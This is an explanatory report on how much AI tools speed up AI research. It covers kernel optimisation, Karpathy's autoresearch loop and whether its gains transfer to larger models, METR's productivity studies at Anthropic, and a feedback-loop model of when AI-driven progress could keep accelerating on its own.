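Kernels vary widely in how much they can be sped up, which an average doesn't show. In a test outside their main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used AccelOpt to raise a convolution kernel from 9.5% of peak to 48.8%, making it 5.1 times as fast. Further optimization could speed it up by at most another factor of 2.05. A different kernel, mainly matrix multiplication, started at about 83% of peak, so it could become at most 1.2 times as fast.

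Other parts of training have little room left for improvement. In Agarwal and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, updating the weights takes 18.2% of each training step. The chip has to read each weight and its correction and write the new weight, which comes to about 88 gigabytes. At a realistic memory speed of 1.5 terabytes a second, that should take about 59 milliseconds. The measured time was 56, so a better kernel for the same update can't help much.

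The maximum possible speed changes if developers change the calculation or the chip. A number format with half as many bits would halve the data in that update, but developers could use it only if the model still trained well. An algorithm that needs less arithmetic also reduces the minimum time, as the experts' version of Muon did. A new chip usually has a higher peak speed, but existing kernels may reach a smaller fraction of it at first.

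### Gains on a calendar

One way to judge the size of a gain is to ask how long ordinary algorithmic progress would take to deliver it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a speed-up of S is worth:

days = 365 × ln S / ln 3

A 1% saving in training time is a speed-up of 1/0.99, so it is worth 3.3 days.

| Gain | Training time saved | Days of progress at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | 1% | 3 |
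| The same kernel, if infinitely fast | 5.3% | 18 |
| The three gains in the stacking example | 18.3% | 67 |
| Cursor's kernel | 28.9% | 113 |

If efficiency improved 2.5 times a year instead of tripling, the 1% saving would equal four days of progress instead of three. Either way, the lead is one-off. To triple efficiency in a year with 1% savings alone, a developer would need about 109 of them, or two a week, each cutting 1% from the training time left after the earlier ones. Narrow tools could contribute noticeably to that total if they found gains across the whole training process, but a single kernel improvement the size of AlphaEvolve's would be too small to see in the trend.

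Cursor's 113 days measure only the lead over its own earlier software, on one kind of hardware. A competitor that already had a good kernel for these layers would gain less.

### Why a 1% saving can still be worth having

A company's savings grow with its spending. At $3 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 GPUs all year costs $263 million, so a 1% saving is worth $2.6 million, or $26 million with 100,000 GPUs. Google has said its efficiency gains bring considerable savings but has not given a figure. The company keeps saving money for as long as it uses the kernel, but its lead over the trend stays at about three days.

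Searching for faster kernels can be very cheap. Running AccelOpt on all 14 kernels in its benchmark cost $139 in language-model use, and the best kernels averaged 1.24 times their original speed. If a $139 search cuts a workload's cost by 1%, it pays for itself once the workload costs $13,900. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5,807 for a similar result, which would break even at about $581,000 with the same 1% saving. These figures leave out the chips for testing and the engineers who set up the search, but a large training run costs far more than either break-even amount.

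How much a company saves also depends on where it can use the new kernel. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing in 2024, so a 1% saving in those runs alone would have cut that spending by about 0.1%. A kernel that also works for experiments, rollouts and serving models to customers would save much more.

For a large AI company, saving engineers' time may matter as much as saving computing. If Google's kernel experts use the weeks or months that AlphaEvolve saved them to improve a part that takes 30% of the training run, the indirect gain could easily exceed the original 1%.

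## Do gains found in one setting carry over to others?

A kernel that cuts training time by 1% keeps saving time only if the next run is similar. The next model may be larger, run on a different chip, use different code or have a new architecture. A gain may carry over after some of these changes but not others.

### From small models to large ones

Like program search, an AI agent that improves training code has to test its ideas on small models. Its results matter for frontier development only if they also hold for larger models.

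A well-known test of whether gains carry over is *autoresearch* (2026), by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently. It gives a coding agent a file that trains a small language model. The agent changes the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures how well the model predicts new text. It keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise goes back to the previous version. The agent can try about 12 changes an hour, and it may change anything in the file, including the model's architecture. A person writes only the agent's instructions.

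In March 2026, Karpathy ran a private version of this loop on nanochat, his project for training small chatbots cheaply. In nanochat, the user chooses the number of layers, and the software works out the width and most other settings. The agent spent about two days on a 12-layer model, tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer model, which is roughly eight times as large because the width grows with the depth. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the training time needed to beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

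This gain is too large to be random variation between identical training runs. Seven runs with the old code averaged 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565, and the best reached 0.2677. Five runs with the new code averaged 0.2690, even though Karpathy had cut the training data per parameter by 8%. That cut accounts for most of the time saved.

It is less clear how well the 20 changes added up. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a second-hand summary of Karpathy's post, calls them additive. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* says that all of them transferred to the larger model, but that this was not a controlled study. The leaderboard gives only one total for the whole set, so a few large gains could hide some small losses.

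Many of the changes corrected things Karpathy had overlooked. For example, one step in the attention calculation lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too widely. A mistake like this probably hurts models of every size, which would explain why the corrections transferred so easily.

Tuned numbers can carry over less reliably. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, on 12-layer models and settled on about 0.5 million tokens. A 26-layer model did better with 1 million, and the switch was the main reason the record fell from 2.91 hours to 2.76. He then replaced the fixed number with a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. The project's guide, *nanochat* (2026), now requires every change to work at all depths.

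Going from 12 layers to 24 is also a small step compared with going from 24 layers to a frontier model. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the 24-layer model takes about 64 times as much computing to train as the 12-layer one. A GPT-2-level model in nanochat takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train, while frontier models take more than 10²⁵, at least 250,000 times as many.

Karpathy expects AI companies to carry gains from small models to larger ones in stages. Agents would tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Testing all 700 changes separately on the 24-layer model would have taken about 58 days on Karpathy's eight-GPU machine, while testing only the best 20 would take less than two days. Karpathy calls the remaining work "just engineering", though he admits that it is much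 more complex at scale. A frontier developer's training code is vastly longer than the 630 lines his agent worked on.

### Why the starting code matters

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a similar job, speeding up training code, but the gains are much larger. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled person working four to eight hours achieves a speed-up of 4 times.

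Karpathy's agent made training only 1.12 times as fast. The two tests used different rules and agents, but much of the gap in speedup probably comes from the starting code, because Karpathy had already spent a long time tuning his.

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to train a model, and the best possible version takes 2. An agent that finds the best version makes training 50 times faster. If an engineer had already cut the time to 10 minutes, the same agent could write the same program and make training only 5 times faster.

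Frontier developers start from code that many engineers have already tuned, which leaves much less room for improvement. A small model's training code also leaves out much of what makes frontier training difficult, such as moving data between thousands of chips.

Every Claude model starts from the same code, so the rise shows that the models have become better optimisers, but not that their improvements would work elsewhere. For example, the safety-training method that Anthropic's agents found made no clear difference to a production model.

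### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computing. Because f depends on C, the gain can change with scale.

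The researchers first removed modern components from small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These included the position encoding, the normalisation and the optimiser, which updates the weights. Most components were worth less than a factor of 2, and their value changed little as the models grew. This fits Karpathy's result, since many of his agent's changes involved similar components.

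The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from replacing an LSTM, an older kind of network, with a modern Transformer multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain from the whole change was only 7.9 times.

The basic switch from LSTMs to Transformers became more valuable simply because models got larger. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the amounts of computing developers used in 2017.

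In one reconstruction, algorithms improved by an estimated factor of 3,360 between the LSTM and the methods of 2023, measured at 2023's scale. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else counted contributed about 2.6. The exact shares are uncertain because these figures are extrapolated far beyond the largest model in the study, which had only 29 million parameters.

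The factor of 3.7 came from correcting a small-scale result that did not hold for larger models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more computing should put most of it into larger models and relatively little into more training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and Kaplan's becomes noticeably less efficient only with much larger models.

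Later researchers traced part of the mistake to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how quickly to raise the learning rate at the start of training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are also unusually hard to tune. Researchers commonly try a small grid of settings, but may need to try hundreds of configurations before a small model shows the same trend as larger ones. Agents are well suited to that work because each run takes little compute. Even with better tuning, long extrapolations remain risky because small errors grow as the gap in model size widens.

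A search like autoresearch can also discard an idea that would have helped a larger model. Suppose a new design is 2% less efficient than the old one in a five-minute run, but its relative efficiency rises by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing. The search would reject the new design after five minutes, even though it would be 1.58 times as efficient as the old one with 100,000 times as much computing (0.98 × 1.1⁵). If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable past improvements grew with scale, small experiments are likely to miss some of the best ideas.

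One remedy is to teach agents how the best settings change with scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) describes agents that learn from small experiments how to set up large ones. In a case study on pretraining settings, the trained agent did only 0.67% better than the original agent, but it avoided the original's serious error of extending a small-scale trend too far. The paper concludes that the agents transferred rules for adjusting the settings rather than the settings themselves. Karpathy did the same for batch size.

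### From one chip to another

Kernels often depend on features of a particular chip. Jaber and Jaber give AutoKernel's agent separate advice for two generations of NVIDIA GPU because each copies data into on-chip memory differently. FlashAttention-2 reached 50% to 73% of peak speed on the older A100, but programmers had to write a new version to reach 85% on the H100.

Improvements to a model's design can also depend on the chip. Autoresearch trains each model for a fixed five minutes, so a faster chip gets through more training and may favour a larger model. Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their results. For laptops, he suggests fewer layers, a smaller vocabulary and a simpler attention pattern.

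An agent can write new kernels for the new chip, but the underlying model may never have seen the chip's instruction set, which is the list of basic operations the chip can carry out. In *KernelCraft*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three AI chips, giving them a description of each chip and its instructions. The agents had to write in assembly language, which spells out each instruction. They could check the syntax, run the kernel and compare the contents of memory with the correct result, with a limit of 15 to 25 rounds, depending on the task.

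| | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Custom | Custom | Based on RISC-V, an open standard |
| Length of the description | 15,100 tokens | 5,500 tokens | 5,300 tokens |
| Correct kernels, GPT-5.2 | 55 of 100 | 19 of 110 | 35 of 75 |
| Correct kernels, Gemini 3 Flash | 35 of 100 | 12 of 110 | 29 of 75 |
| Speed of the best kernels relative to the compiler's | 0.64–1.33× | 0.83–1.18× | 0.2–7.9× |

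The chips support different tasks, so the success rates are only roughly comparable. The speeds are for selected tasks that the agents solved.

Nie and colleagues attribute the low success rate on AMD's chip partly to its short description. Coral's description was just as short, but GPT-5.2 did much better on Coral, perhaps because models' training data already covers RISC-V. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 solved all ten tasks, and agents rarely looked up instructions.

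A single example can make up for some missing knowledge. Giving GPT-5.2 a working attention kernel for PLENA raised its success rate on a related kind of attention from one in five to four in five. But in the main tests, GPT-5.2 solved no complete network blocks on any of the three chips.

Even correct kernels were sometimes very slow. Coral's developers had written an expert kernel for one type of convolution. The agent's version took 8 times as many cycles as theirs on one input size, and 30 and 63 times as many on two others. On those two, it was also slower than the compiler's code. The agents' largest gains on Coral came partly from weaknesses in the compiler. In one case, the compiler placed conversions between number formats inside a loop, and the agent found a way to avoid them.

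OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this test, so its success rates are probably out of date. Agents can also adapt well to a chip with little public documentation, as AccelOpt did on two generations of Trainium. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that a kernel-writing agent will be least useful when a chip is completely new, which is also when the chip has the fewest good kernels.

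### From one codebase or laboratory to another

Other programmers quickly adapted autoresearch to their own projects. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran it overnight on a model that uses company data. After 37 experiments, he reported a 19% improvement in performance, according to Kahn. He also applied a variant to Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web page templates, which is unrelated to training AI. The programmer Simon Willison describes dozens of small improvements that together made Liquid 53% faster. AutoKernel applies autoresearch's loop to kernels instead of training code.

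These success stories show that the loop can work in very different codebases if the user supplies a way to score each change. But users chose to share them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the loop fails.

Training can also give an agent research skills that carry over to new tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), models trained on automatically generated research problems improved on a separate benchmark, MLAgentBench. The gain was 0.101 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.294 for one with 14 billion. On the autoresearch task, the trained models improved the result by 5% on their first attempt. Some of the benchmark gain may come from familiarity with the format of such tasks.

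The improvements an agent finds often carry over to fewer settings than the agent itself does. The fix for the missing multiplier in nanochat's attention, for example, is useful only to projects with the same omission. A new method can spread much further. Muon, the optimiser behind one of D2K-BENCH's tasks, was developed by people competing to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. Chinese companies later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

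Even good methods and datasets do not work everywhere. Karpathy tried several well-known datasets in nanochat, and each made the results worse. He then switched to ClimbMix, an NVIDIA dataset that another contributor had suggested, and the record time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. That was more than twice the gain from his agent's 20 changes.

Agents may be especially useful for testing ideas from other projects. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a version of the GPT-2 speed contest. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining existing methods but struggled to think of new ones, and they needed human records to keep improving. In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told his agent to look for ideas in the contest's code. The agent adapted some of the contest's architecture changes, made other improvements, and cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

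This can help a developer catch up with the best published methods, but it cannot provide methods that competitors keep secret. If several companies run similar searches in private, they may pay to find the same improvements. Each company's training becomes faster, but the best training code in the industry improves by less than the sum of their gains.

### From one generation to the next

A new generation can change the model, the chip and the code at once. Kernels for LSTMs lost most of their value to language-model developers when Transformers replaced them, and today's attention kernels would lose theirs if a new architecture didn't use attention. A new number format or different matrix sizes can also make a tuned kernel obsolete. General methods and rules tend to last longer because they don't depend on one set of dimensions.

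When kernels can be found quickly, it matters less how long each one stays useful. Suppose a company uses a chip for 24 months, and better kernels would double its speed. If engineers need 12 months to write them, the chip does 12 + 2 × 12 = 36 months' worth of work at the original speed. If an agent writes equally good kernels in one month, the chip does 1 + 2 × 23 = 47 months' worth, or 31% more.

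The company can use the agent again for the next chip, even though the old kernels are no longer useful. But if nothing else changes, the advantage will again be 31%, without building on the previous one. It would grow only if the agent became faster or found better kernels, as it might with a stronger language model.

Repeating the search is much harder for changes to how a model learns than for kernels, which a developer can test at full size in seconds or minutes. Checking whether Karpathy's 20 changes still help a new frontier architecture would require long training runs, and running one for each change would cost far more than the original search. The developer would have to test most of the changes on smaller models and accept the risk that some will not transfer.

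## Have AI laboratories become measurably faster?

Tests of individual tools can't show whether a whole laboratory has become faster, because some gains don't transfer and others speed up work that wasn't a bottleneck. Researchers have therefore tried to measure laboratories and their staff directly, by counting code, asking people how much AI helps them, timing developers with and without it, and tracking how quickly new models improve. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up.

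The studies' results differ so widely partly because they measure different things. A programmer who writes more code may not finish more projects, and a company that finishes more projects may not build better models sooner. The studies also count every use of AI, including general coding agents, so none isolates the effect of narrow AI tools.

### More code per engineer

Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold after staying constant for four years. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise, which began when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic doesn't reward engineers for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their work.

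When code takes less effort to write, people do jobs they would once have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says that work of this kind wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

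Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. As an illustration, suppose that research output depends on code in this way:

output multiplier = (code multiplier)ˢ

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much research depends on code. Eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output if s is 0.5, and twice the output if s is one third. But if the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the output multipliers fall to 2 and 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

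Anthropic reports that by August its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include this waiting, agents do about 1.2 hours of active work per employee hour.

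Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so Anthropic hiring more productive people can't fully explain the result. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had more work suited to them, which would exaggerate the tools' effect.

### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the company's strongest internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos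 5 a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey results provided little evidence about risk, citing the sample size and the wording and framing of the questions.

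Between February and April, METR (2026) ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. METR asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

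In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

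METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain. People tend to use an agent where it helps most, and doing those tasks ten times as fast does not make all their work ten times as valuable.

### Trials with and without AI

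METR ran randomised trials, which don't depend on people's impressions. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
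| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The 19% slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) considers it very weak evidence of how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

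Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 50% of the time on a third of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 20%. If developers hold back every task in the first group, the trial will find a saving of only 5%.

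METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The work also became harder to time because developers often did something else while an agent was running. METR could assign AI to some developers and not to others, instead of deciding task by task. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to hold back, but recruiting would be even harder because participants might have to work entirely without AI.

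### From faster staff to faster progress

People still have to check much of what agents produce. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output, according to Wilmers and colleagues. The share of interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, which would help but still leave many for human reviewers to find.

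AI research depends on chips and time for experiments as well as on staff, so making staff more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount. Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast. It puts the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8 times. Anthropic has said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would be about 40 times if the observed gain was fourfold.

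Under all of these estimates, a fourfold gain is too small to double the pace of AI progress. A true twelvefold gain would be enough under the first two estimates but not under Anthropic's.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates the company's AI research work on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

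Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so a change in how those models rate the work could change the result.

The index measures who does the work, and a laboratory could hand over many tasks to AI without finishing its next model any sooner. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads once took 26% of the total time and now takes none. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up much of the work it does not lead.

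### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September, the company concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that this had not happened. But it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

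METR reached a higher figure in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

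METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, that share means AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. This is slightly less than a doubling, but the uncertainty is large enough that AI alone could have doubled the pace.

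METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace on the index look faster by comparison. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

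Much of the gain may instead have come in a single jump. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when Mythos arrived and a slope afterwards 1.63 times as steep as before. This also fits the data well. Because a jump happens only once, future progress would be slower on this reading than on METR's.

The case for a steeper slope relies on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos brought a jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders also can't see most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

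Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Why a steady trend fits two stories

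There is little sign of a new acceleration across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. The growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Agents wrote very little of the code at AI companies then, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

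The choice of models can also make progress appear to speed up. For example, a chart of record scores gains more points if companies release small updates more often. Epoch AI checked for this by choosing and spacing the scores in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all of them.

A steady trend could mean that AI has not sped up research, or that AI has sped it up just enough to offset harder problems. Suppose that 100 units of research effort raised the score by 15 points last year. This year, the remaining problems are twice as hard, so the same effort would add only 7.5 points. If AI doubles the effective effort to 200 units, the score rises by 15 points again, just as it would if the problems had stayed equally hard and AI had contributed nothing.

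The second story is plausible because research often gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed increasing research effort to keep improving at a steady pace. AI companies have also added staff and chips, which could offset the growing difficulty without any help from AI. To tell the stories apart, researchers need to know both how much progress was made each year and how much effort went into it.

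One company can also speed up while the frontier advances at a steady pace. Suppose a company starts the year 10 points behind the leader and gains 29 points while the leader gains 15. It finishes 4 points ahead, so the best score in the industry rises by 19 points, much less than the company gained. If the company keeps its newest models private, the public chart won't show all of those 19 points.

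Evidence from everyday work gives less support to the idea of a rapid acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success, measured by how long a person would need. He reports that this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can score, while real work is messier.

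Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could hide some of their progress. Benchmarks have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, but that those skills are also becoming harder to measure.

Naam's findings don't directly contradict METR's. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail, and METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks while agents at OpenAI make much slower progress on messier research.

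## When would the gains feed on themselves?

Progress keeps speeding up on its own only if each improvement in AI leads to even larger ones. Better tools might instead double a company's pace of progress once, then leave it at that new speed for years.

Cunningham and colleagues express this idea as a condition researchers can check against data. Their September 2026 estimates fall below the threshold, but other plausible estimates exceed it.

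### The loop, one link at a time

The model starts from work the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, but ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Suppose a team raises efficiency by 10% in a year, from 100 to 110. Once efficiency reaches 200, the team has to add 20 units a year to keep efficiency growing at 10%. If each 1% rise in efficiency increases the number of units the team adds per year by only 0.5%, it adds about 14 units, and growth falls to 7%.

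The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If both have grown steadily for years, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

AI adds two links to this model. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model adds to the research effort. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop:

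L = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If L is greater than 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, even if the company adds no staff or chips, so the acceleration sustains itself. If L is less than 1, each gain is smaller than the one before.

### What the current estimates give

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. This is a response of 6.5 in the formula's units. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in training compute.

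The remaining term is how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The loop strength is then:

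L = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

A 1% gain in efficiency would therefore raise the index by 0.065 points. That would increase research effort by 0.59% and eventually increase efficiency by another 0.59%.

### Faster growth below the threshold

A loop strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate by how much, but the answer follows from their model if the elasticities stay constant. Let h be the growth rate that staff, chips and other outside inputs would produce without feedback, and let g be the growth rate with it. Feedback adds L × g, so:

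g = h + L × g

g = h / (1 − L)

At a loop strength of 0.5, steady growth is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. Efficiency that would have tripled each year rises ninefold instead, because two years' growth fits into one. Growth is 2.4 times as fast at a loop strength of 0.59, 5 times as fast at 0.8 and 10 times as fast at 0.9.

This faster growth still depends on outside inputs. If staff and chip numbers stop growing, h falls to zero and progress gradually slows. Above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating even if those numbers stopped growing.

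METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI alone raised the company's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If that pace has settled, the loop strength is 1 − 1/1.7 = 0.41. The loop strength would be higher if some of the effect is still to come, and lower if much of the gain was a one-off jump.

### How rough the estimates are

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain, and developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. The tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume is an estimate for pretraining. The other estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year for small models, through 2.5 times for frontier models, to 10 times when researchers count all stages of training.

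If efficiency rises tenfold each year while research effort triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 instead of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

The effect of capability on research is even less certain. Staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8. The fourfold gain is also only in the productivity of staff, who are one input to research among several. If staff account for a third of research effort, roughly their share of costs in one estimate, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

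The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change | Loop strength | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 2.4× as fast |
| Staff productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.29 | 1.4× as fast |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2× as fast |
| Efficiency grows 2.5× a year | 0.49 | 2.0× as fast |
| Return to research is 1.2 | 0.70 | 3.4× as fast |
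| Return to research is 1.9 | 1.11 | Keeps accelerating |
| Efficiency grows 10× a year | 1.23 | Keeps accelerating |

The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. If the last 8 of the 16 points brought the entire fourfold gain, each of them would be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

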